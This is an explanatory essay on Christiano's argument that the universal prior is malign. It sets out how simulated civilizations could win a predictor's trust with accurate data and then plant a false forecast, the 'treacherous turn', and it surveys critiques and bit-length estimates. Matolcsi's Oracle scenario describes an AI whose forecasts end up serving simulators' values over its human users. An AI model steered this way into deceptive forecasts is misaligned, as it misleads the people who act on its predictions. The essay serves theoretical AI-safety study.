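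Its designers could tell it to ignore simulations from the start, but they would need a formal rule for recognizing simulations among all the programs that fit the data. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that research into which civilizations might run simulations, and with what resources, could in principle lead to an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations, though this might be very difficult in practice.

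## How could agents inside a simulated universe steer its predictions?

Christiano's 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* applies this worry to forecasts of any kind. Christiano argued that when someone uses the universal distribution for an important decision, a large share of the weight, perhaps most of it, belongs to programs that compute other universes, whose inhabitants deliberately choose the data. A prior is malign if it gives substantial weight to such hypotheses and the inhabitants' goals are unlike the predictor's. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 that restate, extend or dispute the argument.

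In Christiano's example, a predictor records the signal from a camera, eliminates every program that doesn't print the recorded bits, and uses the rest to forecast what comes next. A good deal of money depends on the forecast. One of the remaining programs computes our universe and reads out the camera's signal, and Christiano's argument is about the other programs that remain.

### Christiano's argument

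1. A short program computes a large universe with simple laws and runs it for an immensely long time. Life arises somewhere and spreads, until agents with goals control most of that universe.
2. These inhabitants work out their own physics and find that it has a short description on some reference machine. They infer that their conduct affects the universal distribution for that machine, because it affects what the program that computes them prints.
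3. They can't see the output, so they guess. They list the shortest output rules that could read data from their universe, and take control of the places those rules would read.
4. They work out which data predictors elsewhere feed into the universal distribution, and write accurate copies of those data in the places they control. Programs that predict badly drop out, so theirs gains weight.
5. When a false forecast would serve their goals, they write one.

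Christiano calls the last step the treacherous turn. The inhabitants have a motive to take it whenever a forecast controls something they want. Mark Xu's 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a predictor that is deciding which program to write and run next. The inhabitants could make it predict good results from a program that serves them, or even from one that recreates them in the predictor's universe.

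To illustrate the third step, Xu describes a program that computes our own universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if not. Anyone who could move iron to the Moon would control that program's output. The rule is so long that the program has very little weight, so inhabitants would look for shorter rules. In a universe made of cells on a grid, for example, they might choose a cell near the starting pattern. We assume for now that inhabitants could find and control the right places, though critics doubt this.

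Christiano has in mind a predictor that reasons about the distribution in the abstract, without having to run any of these programs, so it must work out what their inhabitants would write. The inhabitants therefore need a decision theory that treats being correctly predicted as a reason to act. Christiano accepts that if few of them reason this way, they have less weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

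Christiano later illustrated this with a story in which our own descendants are the inhabitants. They discover that their physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. From simulating enormous numbers of civilizations, they also know that about one in a million defines induction using Turing machines. Because they see nothing else deep or natural about such machines, they take the discovery as a clue that they may exist within someone's reasoning about the universal distribution. They use a tiny fraction of their resources to write data into every feature of their universe that a short output rule might read, and they never find out whether it worked. Christiano doesn't think the story is realistic, but it shows that the plan requires only patience and ordinary curiosity about physics.

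### Why a detour can be shorter

The shortest way to predict a camera on Earth could involve another universe for the same reason that a program in python^10 might call exec. Python^10 is Xu's name for a version of Python in which the programmer must type each letter or digit ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. A Python program that prints "Hello, world!" has 22 characters. Its direct translation into python^10 has 67, because the five letters of "print" become 50.

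The detour is to write exec, which takes 40 characters, and then put the ordinary Python program in quotation marks. This version has 66 characters, one fewer than the direct translation, and the difference grows with the length of the program. For a program with 1,000 letters outside quotation marks, the direct translation uses 10,000 characters for those letters, while the detour uses 1,000 plus a fixed 44.

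The laws of another universe are also a fixed overhead. Xu considers four programs that predict what a person will type. The first computes the person's immediate surroundings, the second computes the whole Earth, the third computes our universe from its beginning, and the fourth computes a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Our universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now, so the third program saves bits on its starting state but needs a long pointer to the typist. The fourth is the shortest only if the other universe's inhabitants can find the typist with far fewer bits than a pointer would take.

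### The anthropic update

Christiano thinks these agents can steer predictions because of the anthropic update, which means conditioning on the fact that a predictor will use these data for an important decision.

A plain physical program needs enough code to pick out the camera's signal from everything else in the universe that an output rule could read. Almost all of the alternatives are useless to anyone, such as the temperature at a point inside a star or the jiggling of a dust grain, but the program still has to exclude them because the universal distribution has no built-in preference for data that someone is using.

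The inhabitants' program doesn't contain this code. The inhabitants know what a decision is, and they have no reason to forecast the temperature inside a star, because nobody would act on the forecast. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's description of their search. The inhabitants look for places where someone is using the universal distribution to make important decisions. They weight each place by its importance to them and by how much weight the predictor there gives to their own universe and output rule. Then they pick one at random and send their best forecast of the data that will arrive there.

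The random choice still uses up bits. A data stream that the inhabitants choose with probability 2^-n gets 2^-n of their program's weight, as if the program contained an n-bit pointer. The question is whether this takes fewer bits than a real pointer.

Suppose the plain program needs 2,000 bits for our laws, and 300 for the pointer and output rule that find the camera. The inhabitants' program needs 128 bits for its own laws, starting state and output rule. Only one such universe in a thousand adopts the strategy, which costs another 10 bits. If the inhabitants favour simple universes as much as the distribution does, they choose ours with probability 2^-2000. If our universe contains 2^40 important data streams, choosing this one costs 40 bits more. The total is 2,178 bits, against 2,300 for the plain program, so the inhabitants have 2^122 times as much weight. If their universe took more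 than 250 bits instead of 128, the plain program would win. (Both hypotheses also need bits for the outcomes of chance events in our universe. The inhabitants can pick these at random, as a plain program does, so the cost is the same.)

Christiano also makes the point in terms of probability distributions. Let q be the distribution of data streams that reach predictors who use the universal distribution for important decisions, weighted by importance. For every other distribution ν,

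$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{\nu(x)} \ge 0$$

So no rival can assign the data a higher log probability than q does, on average over those predictors. Inhabitants who sample from q can expect to gain weight relative to any rival hypothesis, or at least not lose any, as long as they remain accurate. But a rival can still do better for a particular predictor, and the inequality doesn't determine how much weight the inhabitants start with.

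The update also includes the reference machine. A predictor whose machine makes the inhabitants' universe complicated gives their output little weight, so they can concentrate on predictors whose machine makes it simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine. Ignoring the others lets the inhabitants put a million to a billion times as much effort into each remaining target, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in 1,000 is worth influencing, ignoring the rest saves 10 more. A plain physical program gets neither saving, because its pointer has to single out our predictor from all those that use other machines or are used for trivial decisions.

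One critic suspected that the saving of 20 to 30 bits was not real. Inhabitants whose universe is simple on our predictor's machine would care most about other universes that are simple on that machine. If our universe is simple only on a different machine, they would have less reason to influence it, which could cancel the saving. Christiano answered that the predictor also uses its own machine to weigh the plain program. Inhabitants who use that machine to decide which universes matter therefore give ours as much weight as the plain program does, and they already know which machine our predictor uses. The critic agreed that the saving was real.

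### Could an honest program make the same update?

Another short program might make the anthropic update directly, by sampling from the data streams that predictors use for important decisions. It would have no inhabitants to manipulate the predictions. If it were shorter than the program with inhabitants, its unmanipulated forecasts would dominate.

Christiano doubts this because such a program would have to describe the universal distribution, including its reference machine, in the machine's own language. He thinks even simple interpreters of this kind are much longer than the programs for the simplest universes that can support life. A universe's program doesn't need to define prediction or importance, because evolution produces agents who understand both.

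A critic replied that evolution has a similar overhead, since only universes that can perform general computation are likely to produce advanced life. If simple laws can give rise to a civilization, they might as easily give rise to the direct calculation. The critic's best guesses were about 30 bits for the direct program and about 96 for the route through inhabitants, including 20 for the inhabitants' decision to interfere at all. Those 20 bits mean that only about one civilization in a million would try, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Nobody has written either program, so both sides are relying on intuition about what is simple.

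*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* takes a position in between. It calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the inhabitants' universe Adversaria. The Adversaria hypothesis can leave out most of the bits that point to the predictor's planet, because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about planets with decision-makers. But Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life everywhere, so they already contain most of what a program needs to recognize intelligence. A program that finds Predictoria's sensors by looking for intelligent life therefore can't need many more bits than Adversaria's laws take. On this reasoning, the Adversaria hypothesis is a serious rival to the plain hypothesis but doesn't overwhelm it.

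### Sixteen bytes and a megabyte

Xu tries to estimate the length of the inhabitants' program from Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the 6-byte version, and a friend who writes such programs estimates that it really contains about 4 bytes of information.

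The starting pattern takes more information to specify. The smallest pattern known to grow forever in the Game of Life has 10 live cells, and a closely related game has a self-copying pattern with 12. Xu guesses that a pattern which eventually produces intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 square of cells, which takes 8 bytes to specify. An output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps" takes perhaps 2 more bytes. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

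Only the code lengths and the two small patterns are facts. An eight-by-eight square has 2^64 possible patterns, and nobody knows whether any of them leads to intelligent life. A pattern can grow forever without anything evolving in it. Choosing the shortest code is also generous, because it assumes a reference machine on which the Game of Life is almost a built-in command. Xu defends this choice by arguing that inhabitants would concentrate on predictors who use such machines. But someone worried about one particular predictor needs to know whether some inhabited universe has a short program on that predictor's machine. Christiano thinks this is true of most simple machines, and expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can compute universes hospitable to life.

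Xu compares the 16 bytes with the information in the predictor's observations, which show that the predictor is using the universal distribution with a particular reference machine and that the decision is important. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more, and concludes that any program that fits the observations must be at least that long. Specifying the inhabitants' universe would then take up a negligible part of the program, leaving room for a million bytes of further detail that makes the inhabitants more likely to target this decision. Xu acknowledges that this reasoning may be backwards.

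The megabyte is probably the weakest number in the argument, because a long record can have a short program. A universe with 16,000 bits of laws can contain any number of libraries. The relevant quantity is the number of bits the plain program needs to find this predictor, minus the number the inhabitants need. By Xu's own guesses, ignoring unsuitable machines and unimportant decisions saves only 30 to 40 bits, not the eight million in a megabyte. The table puts the estimates on one scale.

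| Item | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants' universe and output rule (Xu) | costs 128, range 80 to 8,000 | Guess, partly from real code lengths |
| Weight of all inhabited universes together (Christiano) | costs 20 to 30 | Guess, in place of the figure above |
| One civilization in 1,000 adopts the strategy | costs 10 | Illustration |
| Ignoring predictors with unsuitable machines | saves 20 to 30 | Guess |
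| Ignoring unimportant decisions | saves 10 | Guess |
| Ignoring data that nobody uses for any decision | saves an unknown amount | No estimate |

The second row is Christiano's guess that, among programs that do anything interesting, inhabitants have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight. With that figure, the known savings in bits roughly offset the extra bits needed. With Xu's central figure, the savings fall about 100 bits short.

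The outcome therefore depends on the last row. Hutter used 75 bits to locate the Sun in an index of all the stars that have ever existed. If only one star in a trillion has a predictor nearby, inhabitants can skip the rest and save about 40 of those bits. They also don't need the code that recognizes a camera in a description of fields and particles. Nobody has measured the length of that code, but it could easily be hundreds or thousands of bits. If it is long, the inhabitants have a large advantage, unless an honest program can make the same update in fewer bits.

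Xu points out that the prior is malign if even one civilization wants to interfere and is simpler than the programs that predict equally well without manipulation, even though most civilizations may be too complicated or may not care.

### Where the lie is written

A program whose code tells it to predict the first million bits correctly and then switch to false predictions needs everything an accurate program needs, plus the instruction to switch. Specifying a switch after bit 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, unless the number happens to have a shorter description, so this program has about a millionth of the accurate program's weight.

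The inhabitants' program contains no such instruction, only some laws, a starting state and an output rule. The inhabitants' decision to be accurate and then lie follows from those laws. Christiano compared the objection to arguing that a program for the whole universe must be longer than a program for the Earth in 1997, because the universe includes it. That argument fails because a short program can compute something complicated along the way.

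Christiano suspects that some inhabitants would keep making good predictions. If these honest inhabitants have as much weight as the liars, a lie gets a probability of at most one half, and the true observation then eliminates the liars for good. Liars can therefore interfere only rarely, but they can choose when, because the bound on total error doesn't restrict when the errors occur.

Suppose manipulated programs have 99 per cent of the weight and honest programs have the other 1 per cent. If all the manipulated programs give a false forecast at the same moment, that forecast gets a probability of 99 per cent. If their false forecasts are spread evenly over 100 important moments, the first gets only about 1 per cent. Each outcome rules out the programs that forecast it falsely, so the next group has a larger share of the remaining weight. By the hundredth moment, the false forecast gets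 almost 50 per cent. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* predicts that simulators will lose weight as important moments pass without interference, but so slowly that they might influence a predictor for many years.

### Rival inhabitants

Inhabitants of many universes might try to steer the predictions, and their goals would differ. For any decision, one might expect as many to push one way as the other. They might foresee that their efforts would cancel out and decide not to try.

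Xu gives several reasons to doubt this. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one universe may dominate on any given machine. If its program is 10 bits shorter than the next shortest, it has 1,024 times the weight. Inhabitants with different goals also care about different decisions, and might rarely compete to influence the same one.

Even rivals with equal weight could take turns influencing the predictor. If 100 universes have equal weight and their agents have opposed goals, the agents in each universe can interfere with a probability of 1 per cent. Each group would then control about a hundredth of the decisions in expectation, which may be worthwhile if the decisions control vast resources. Some opportunities would be wasted because, with independent choices, exactly one group interferes about 37 per cent of the time, none does about 37 per cent of the time, and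 two or more collide in the remaining 26 per cent or so.

The rivals might do better by acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would agree to. Christiano expects inhabitants to reach such a compromise early in their history and use their joint influence for shared goals, but calls this a minority view. One forum participant asked whether anybody had described even a toy collection of worlds in which such trade is rational. Someone replied with a sketch of how agents who know each other's source code can prove things about each other's choices. That case differs considerably from a bargain among civilizations that know each other only through theory.

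Even if the manipulations cancelled out, the forecast wouldn't be accurate. Suppose manipulated programs have 98 per cent of the weight. Half of that weight is on programs that predict a bridge will hold, and half is on programs that predict it will collapse. The unmanipulated programs all give the bridge a 100 per cent chance of holding. The predictor then gives it a 51 per cent chance of holding. No inhabitants have gained the influence they wanted, but the predictor has lost almost all the information from the unmanipulated programs.

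### What it costs the inhabitants

The universal distribution doesn't penalize a program for running longer, but running time still matters to the inhabitants, who have to simulate other universes, find the predictors in them and forecast what those predictors will observe. They could use the same computers for things they value directly, so they might decide that a little influence over those predictors isn't worth the computation.

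Xu answers that inhabitants need to do most of this work only once. After they understand how civilizations come to use the universal distribution, each further target takes little extra effort. Some universes also contain far more computing power than others. Christiano adds that inhabitants can calculate a forecast once and then write it in many places.

They can also save resources by acting only some of the time. Suppose the inhabitants' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest ones, or 99.9 per cent of the total. If the inhabitants carry out the plan with a probability of 1 per cent, they use 99 per cent fewer resources on average. Their programs' weight falls by a factor of 100 (less than seven bits), which still leaves them with ten times the weight of the honest programs, or about 91 per cent of the total.

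The inhabitants have a harder time saving computation when the predictor's observations depend on fine historical detail. If they lack the compute to simulate our history exactly, they will predict less accurately than a plain program that computes it in full. Christiano accepts that this could make the exact distribution benign once it has enough real data. But a predictor that only reasons about the distribution can't compute the exact history either, so it might be unable to tell a careful forgery from the real history.

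The benefit of manipulating the distribution depends on what other civilizations do. If nobody else manipulated it, the first civilization to try would gain a lot of influence for little effort. Christiano infers that manipulation would increase until further attempts weren't worth the effort, by which point manipulators would have most of the weight. This assumes that there are many predictors to manipulate. As Xu notes, if every civilization recognized the danger and avoided the distribution, nobody would have a reason to interfere with it. The danger would return if some civilization had so much computing power that it began to use a close approximation as soon as it thought of one. In the comments on the 2024 post, nostalgebraist argues that would-be manipulators might also rely on the distribution. If they expect others to reason as they do, they should expect that deciding to manipulate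 it means being manipulated too.

### Forecasting the uncomputable

nostalgebraist's main objection is that no amount of effort would be enough. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal distribution or simulate anyone who does. The predictors they study must be using some computable substitute. Their behaviour affects the exact distribution, but they can't work out which effects on it they would prefer. They may understand the substitute well enough to have preferences about it, but it isn't clear that their behaviour affects the substitute.

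Self-reference makes the task harder. The predictor that the inhabitants simulate must itself consider the program that computes them, so their simulation eventually contains a copy of them. Suppose everything in the simulation runs at least a thousand times slower than they do, and the predictor reads their output at step 10^20 of their universe. Their simulation can't reach that point before step 10^23, long after they had to decide what to write.

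One reply is that inhabitants could reason about what kinds of civilizations exist and what their predictors are likely to conclude, without building a copy of any civilization. Similarly, an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess how officials will choose among the ten and adjust the advice accordingly. According to the same reply, the argument also doesn't need an uncomputable prior. A predictor could use a large finite set of programs that all halt, and some of them might still compute universes with clever inhabitants.

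nostalgebraist accepts that understanding a search may take less power than carrying it out, but thinks the argument depends on this and that nobody has established it. Small errors don't always have small effects. The inhabitants' approximation contains simulated inhabitants who use a rougher approximation, and so on, and the errors might grow at each level until nothing of the original plan is left. Commenters on both sides agreed that settling the point would take a formal model in which inhabitants try to get a message through, and none of them had one.

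## Could those agents find and control the output that is read?

The inhabitants of a computed universe never see the output of its program. For Christiano's argument to work, they have to guess which places an output rule would read, and then control those places. One critic argues that they could learn nothing about the output rule from physics, so they would be guessing blindly. Christiano replies that a blind guess is good enough, because a plain physical program is just as unlikely to read the predictor's camera.

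### A tape that nobody inside can read

The universal distribution is defined using a three-tape machine whose output tape is write-only. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) specifies that the machine's next action depends on its internal state and on what it reads from the input and work tapes. If a program computes a universe, that universe is on the work tape. The contents of the output tape never affect that universe, so its inhabitants can't learn by experiment what the machine has written.

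The critic imagines choosing a machine at random, with equal odds for machines that have the same number of internal states. Then for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine computes the same universe but writes a 0 in that situation. Christiano suggested that inhabitants look for simple places, such as a cell near the starting pattern. The critic answers that the instructions for writing output are independent of the instructions that run the universe, so a place can be very prominent in the universe without being any more likely to affect the output.

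Suppose the machine has ten internal states, one input tape and two work tapes, and each tape holds only 0s and 1s. At any step it reads one of eight combinations of symbols, so it can be in 80 different situations. In each one, it can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. That makes 3^80 possible output rules, or about 1.5 × 10^38, all compatible with the same physics. The inhabitants might discover that internal state 7 controls the large-scale structure of their universe, but the machine would still be no more likely to write most of its output in that state than in any of the other nine. A single guess at the rule has a probability of about 2^-127 of being right, however intelligent the inhabitants are.

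The critic also doubts that sensible agents would act on such a guess. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.9, and another pays either 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensible player takes the 0.9 and doesn't toss a coin to decide whether to believe that the other machine pays 1. In Christiano's argument, any odd decision by the inhabitants adds only a few bits to the program's length. The critic replies that if they need to behave oddly at every stage, their goals explain very little of what they do. The program might then have to specify their behaviour directly, which would make it much longer.

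The critic grants that if somebody runs the inhabitants' universe only while its output matches some data, the inhabitants can infer that the output has matched so far. The critic concludes that they should leave everything alone, since interfering could only spoil the match and a deliberate lie would end the simulation. Christiano rejects the premise that somebody is running their universe. The predictor in his argument reasons about these programs without running them, so it has no simulation to end. The inhabitants can also concentrate on output rules that haven't started writing yet, such as one that reads a camera nobody has built.

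### The camera is a long shot too

None of the 3^80 rules reads a camera, because a machine needs many more internal states to find and decode the camera's record, which might be stored as magnetized spots on a hard drive on a planet moving through space. Christiano therefore considers all possible output rules, including the long ones, and compares the share that reads this particular camera with the share that reads something the inhabitants can control. He thinks the second share is vastly larger.

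In the Game of Life, for example, a hard drive would be a huge, seemingly random arrangement of cells. Inhabitants could instead write the same data into a single cell, one step at a time, so that a much simpler rule could read it. They could also copy the data to many places, use many encodings at once, and favour the region around the starting pattern. In a universe more like ours, inhabitants might use the most energetic particle collisions, arrange clumps of matter the size of stars, or build a quadrillion cameras.

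A rule might swap 0s and 1s, but this matters little because it halves the camera's chances as well as the inhabitants'. A swap also can't make the predictor adopt the opposite of the inhabitants' false forecast. Suppose the inhabitants send photons of one frequency for 1s and another for 0s, first copying the predictor's past data and then adding a false forecast of 1. If the rule reads the frequencies the wrong way round, every bit is reversed, so the predictor eliminates that program at the first bit, long before the forecast.

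The critic agreed that this works if the inhabitants know the predictor's data, and later accepted that they aren't completely ignorant about the output, because writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their universe makes the output slightly more likely to contain it. But the critic still thought this gave them very little influence over the output and no precise control of it.

The 127 bits are the length of the output rule, so they aren't added on top of it. In the previous section's example, the inhabitants' program was 122 bits shorter than the plain one. It used 128 bits for its own universe and output rule, including 16 for the rule by Xu's estimate. If the rule takes 127 bits instead, their program is still 11 bits shorter. So 3^80 can be less of an obstacle than it looks, though the example's numbers are invented. With these numbers, the plain program is shorter only if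 it can find and read the camera in fewer than 289 bits.

This also weakens the slot-machine objection. The inhabitants don't have to believe that their guess is right. The predictor eliminates the programs in which they guessed wrong, so their influence depends on the weight of the programs in which they guessed right, relative to the programs that read the camera. They can reasonably make a guess that is very unlikely to be right if the attempt takes few resources and success would be valuable. If it takes many, the critic is right that they have better uses for those resources.

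Christiano thinks the camera has one real advantage because it exists early in history. A rule such as "find something interesting and read from it" has fewer things to choose from in a young universe than in one full of advanced civilizations. He considers the effect small, but nobody has calculated it. He also challenged the critic to describe a rule for reading the camera that is simpler than every rule the inhabitants could exploit. The critic didn't offer one and argued instead that the camera was the wrong comparison.

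### Channels that are too early or too fast

Some of the simplest output rules are useless to inhabitants. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a rule that reads one cell in the Game of Life, starting at step 0. Living things take a long time to appear, so much of the output is already fixed by then. Similarly, no signal from us could reach most of our own universe in time.

Xu answers, using an argument from Christiano, that the plain program has the same problem. It can't start reading at the Big Bang if the camera's record starts in 2020. Picking out a moment to within a thousandth of a second from 13.8 billion years takes about 69 bits, unless the moment happens to have a shorter description. The inhabitants may need fewer bits, because they can choose when to start. A number such as 2^1000 is enormous but short to write, so they can prepare their data and wait until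 that step to start.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* expresses less confidence about this, suggesting that pointers to very late times may be too complicated. This is a serious problem if the program has to read from a simulation wherever and whenever it happens to run, since most late times have no short description. It is less serious if the inhabitants can save their results and write them out at a time with a short description. But they would have to keep control of the right place until then, and their universe might not remain habitable for 2^1000 steps.

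An output rule could also start writing only after a certain pattern appears in one particular place. If the rule checks that place 2^40 times before the inhabitants control it, a random-looking pattern of 60 bits has about a one in a million chance of appearing there by accident. Specifying the pattern adds up to 60 bits to the program, though the inhabitants could look for a long pattern with a short description.

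A rule may also read too quickly. If it reads a cell at every step, the inhabitants don't have time between steps to work out what a camera on Earth will record. Xu suggests that they calculate the answers in advance and then send them at full speed. The physics of their universe may still prevent them from setting a cell to any value they like at every step. They would then have to use a slower channel, such as a cell that the program reads every thousandth step. Specifying the number 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so this needn't put them at much of a disadvantage.

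### An honest program without inhabitants

The critic prefers to compare the program with inhabitants to the honest program from the previous section, which samples from the same collection of important data streams but has no inhabitants. Both programs need the same number of bits to choose our camera from that collection, so the comparison depends on which needs fewer bits to produce the collection. The table shows how the critic arrived at the guesses of 30 bits for the honest program and 96 for the one with inhabitants.

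| What the program needs | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants with goals appear | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started yet | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy the data that important predictors use | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with inhabitants** | **96** | |
| **Honest program** | **30** | **18–100** |

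A difference of 66 bits would give the honest program about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight. But the ranges are wide, and the critic expected an hour's further thought to move each guess outside its range half the time. If all five items for the inhabitants were at the bottom of their ranges, their total would be only 47 bits. During the exchange, the critic also lowered the estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the inhabitants' original total to 81.

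Christiano's main reply is again that the honest program has to describe the universal distribution and its reference machine, which takes more bits than describing a simple universe. The program could instead refer to whatever distribution the people in some universe are using, but then it would need a way to recognise people and their reasoning.

In a related discussion, another participant argued that whatever makes some data important should also make them easy to describe, so an honest program could find them without any inhabitants. Christiano disagreed, because a camera that guides a robot's decisions is no easier to describe than any other object on Earth. If only one data stream in a quadrillion is important, inhabitants who ignore the rest save about 50 bits. The honest program benefits from ignoring the rest only if it can define importance in fewer than 50 bits.

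Christiano also thinks the inhabitants have a route that takes fewer bits than the one in the table. A program could search many universes for a certain kind of pattern and print the data it finds there. It might look for the string that appears most often, or for whatever is recorded in the highest-energy experiments. Inhabitants could create such a pattern as a beacon. Christiano thinks that for any search for important predictors, there is a simpler search for something inhabitants can make. A search that finds beacons also needs fewer bits to account for the inhabitants' decision to take part, because it mostly finds inhabitants who have already decided to.

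The critic agreed that this would save a lot of bits, but guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The search for beacons also needs rules for choosing between competing beacons and for turning a physical pattern into bits. Accepting more things doesn't necessarily make a search simpler. For example, "find prime numbers" is probably a shorter instruction than "find numbers with fewer than six factors", although every prime number has fewer than six factors.

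Christiano's argument works only if the full description that goes through the inhabitants, including their decision to interfere, takes fewer bits than the honest program. For the critic to be right, the honest program must be shorter, and it must be at least seven bits shorter to keep the inhabitants' share below 1 per cent.

The critic's estimates also imply that the inhabitants outweigh the plain physical program. If the inhabitants need 96 bits, plus 40 to choose our data stream, their total is 136, whereas the plain program in the earlier example needs 300 to find and read the camera. The 96 bits exclude whatever it takes to get beyond trivial outputs such as endless 0s, but that would have to exceed 164 bits to change the result. On these numbers, only the honest program prevents the inhabitants from dominating the forecast.

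### Knowing what to write

Sending a message out of a universe can be easy, but manipulating a predictor requires knowing a good deal about it. One commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* imagines a deterministic universe with a short program and a centre that its inhabitants can reach by rocket. If they leave a plaque there, anyone elsewhere who computes what is at the centre at some late time will read it. The inhabitants in Christiano's argument need to know more, because they have to match a predictor's past data and then choose a lie that serves their goals.

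nostalgebraist doubts that they could. As the previous section explained, they can't compute the universal distribution, and a simulation of a predictor that takes them into account would fall further and further behind. Even a slow simulation might show them where to write, because a channel that the predictor has used once will probably be used again. It wouldn't show them what to write. For that, they would have to forecast the predictor's world beyond the point their simulation had reached, perhaps over an extremely long period.

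The predictors the inhabitants can study also have to finish their calculations, so they probably favour fast programs. The program for the inhabitants' universe is slow, since it has to compute countless irrelevant galaxies before it prints anything useful. Practical predictors would therefore give it little weight, and the inhabitants would have little influence over them. A commenter replied that useful methods of prediction don't always favour fast theories. For example, physicists accept theories that would take an enormous amount of computation to simulate in full.

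nostalgebraist's doubt about whether inhabitants can understand the predictor's search cheaply enough has a more general basis. The predictor searches through many programs, and the inhabitants live in just one of them. If they understood the search well enough to steer it, the predictor could skip the search and consult them.

Chess programs show that an approximation that takes little computation is sometimes enough. To choose a move, a program has to consider the opponent's response, which depends on how the opponent expects the program to respond, and so on. Some programs limit this by treating both sides' moves as random after a certain point, and they still play well. Another commenter imagined several people calculating the volume of a pyramid, each with different measurements. Someone good at geometry can tell which of them have enough information without simulating anyone's thoughts.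 This works because everyone is solving the same well-defined problem and makes no mistakes. Inhabitants, by contrast, would have to predict what another civilization wants, how it builds its predictors and which errors it makes.

nostalgebraist illustrates the danger of small errors with the air next to an aircraft wing, which forms a very thin layer that behaves differently from the rest. A calculation that ignores this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. A theory that ignores the inhabitants' small errors about the predictor might fail in the same way. A defender replied that he or she wasn't certain this problem was different, but thought that approximations were a reasonable place to start because they work in chess and many other games.

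Commenters also considered giving the inhabitants a reflective oracle, the mathematical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. If the inhabitants ask it what they will write and then do the opposite, its only consistent answer is a coin toss. One commenter concluded that any message the inhabitants sent would be close to random noise. The defender objected that this depends on how they respond to the forecast. If they could write any of 2^100 messages but only two are consistent with the oracle's forecasts, knowing this narrows the choice from 100 bits to one. The commenter agreed that an oracle can narrow down the possibilities in such cases. But if the inhabitants do whatever it forecasts, many messages are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which one it will forecast.

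## Is this a defect of the distribution, or a sound reason to suspect a simulation?

If the inhabitants of a simple universe can find and control the right output, a predictor that uses the universal distribution gives a high probability to the hypothesis that simulators are supplying its data. If the evidence supports that hypothesis, the predictor's users should believe it too, and nobody has misled them. Otherwise, the forecasts rest on a belief that the users have good reason to reject. People who accept most of Christiano's argument still disagree about whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

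### An oracle and a treaty

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the universal distribution isn't essential to the problem. Matolcsi imagines an Oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. When an alien civilization demands territory from humanity, humanity's leaders ask the Oracle how likely the president is to approve of their choice ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. The ordinary evidence favours war, but the Oracle predicts that approval is more likely if they give in. The argument has five premises.

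1. Simulating an Oracle and its observations, with nothing else around it, is cheap. For every real decision of this importance, there could be millions of simulated ones.
2. The Oracle can't tell the real case from the simulated ones, so it is probably in a simulation.
3. A natural reason to run such simulations is to influence real Oracles that reason in this way. The simulators can do so by showing simulated Oracles an approving president after surrender and a disapproving one after war.
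4. The Oracle can estimate what simulators want from the values that civilizations tend to have. In the story, the aliens' values are more common than human ones.
5. People act on the Oracle's probabilities.

Christiano's version depends on the length of descriptions rather than the number of simulations. The simulators may run only one simulation, but they run it in a simple universe, at a location with a short description. Matolcsi thinks the universal distribution is needed only because the universe may be infinite. There would then be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and comparing them would require some system of weights.

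If this is right, several of the objections in the last two sections lose their force. Even if life can't arise in very simple universes, or can't control a place that a short output rule would read, the argument can still rely on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations. This version of the argument is weaker, because those simulators need resources for every copy they run, whereas a program that is 100 bits shorter gets about 10^30 times the weight without anyone using extra resources.

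The fourth premise drew the most objections. One commenter argued that the simulators are as likely to favour one side as the other, so we should ignore their influence. Matolcsi replied that all possible simulators share an interest in having us hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value on average and then serves those values.

Even a slight preference among the simulators could outweigh a large difference in the real world. Suppose that, on the ordinary evidence, war has a 90 per cent chance of approval and surrender has a 20 per cent chance, but the Oracle is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. If the simulators' preferences make approval 51 per cent likely after surrender and 49 per cent likely after war, the Oracle will forecast a 51.0 per cent chance of approval for surrender and 49.0 per cent for war.

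### The farmer and the milkmaid

In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet will be given to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in detail just to influence an Oracle, and the Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed.

Suppose that for each real crisis there are ten detailed simulations of the whole society and a million simulations of the Oracle alone. If each case counts equally, the Oracle is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation of itself alone. The farmer exists only in the real case and the ten detailed simulations, so the farmer assigns that hypothesis zero probability. The two could still disagree after sharing all their data.

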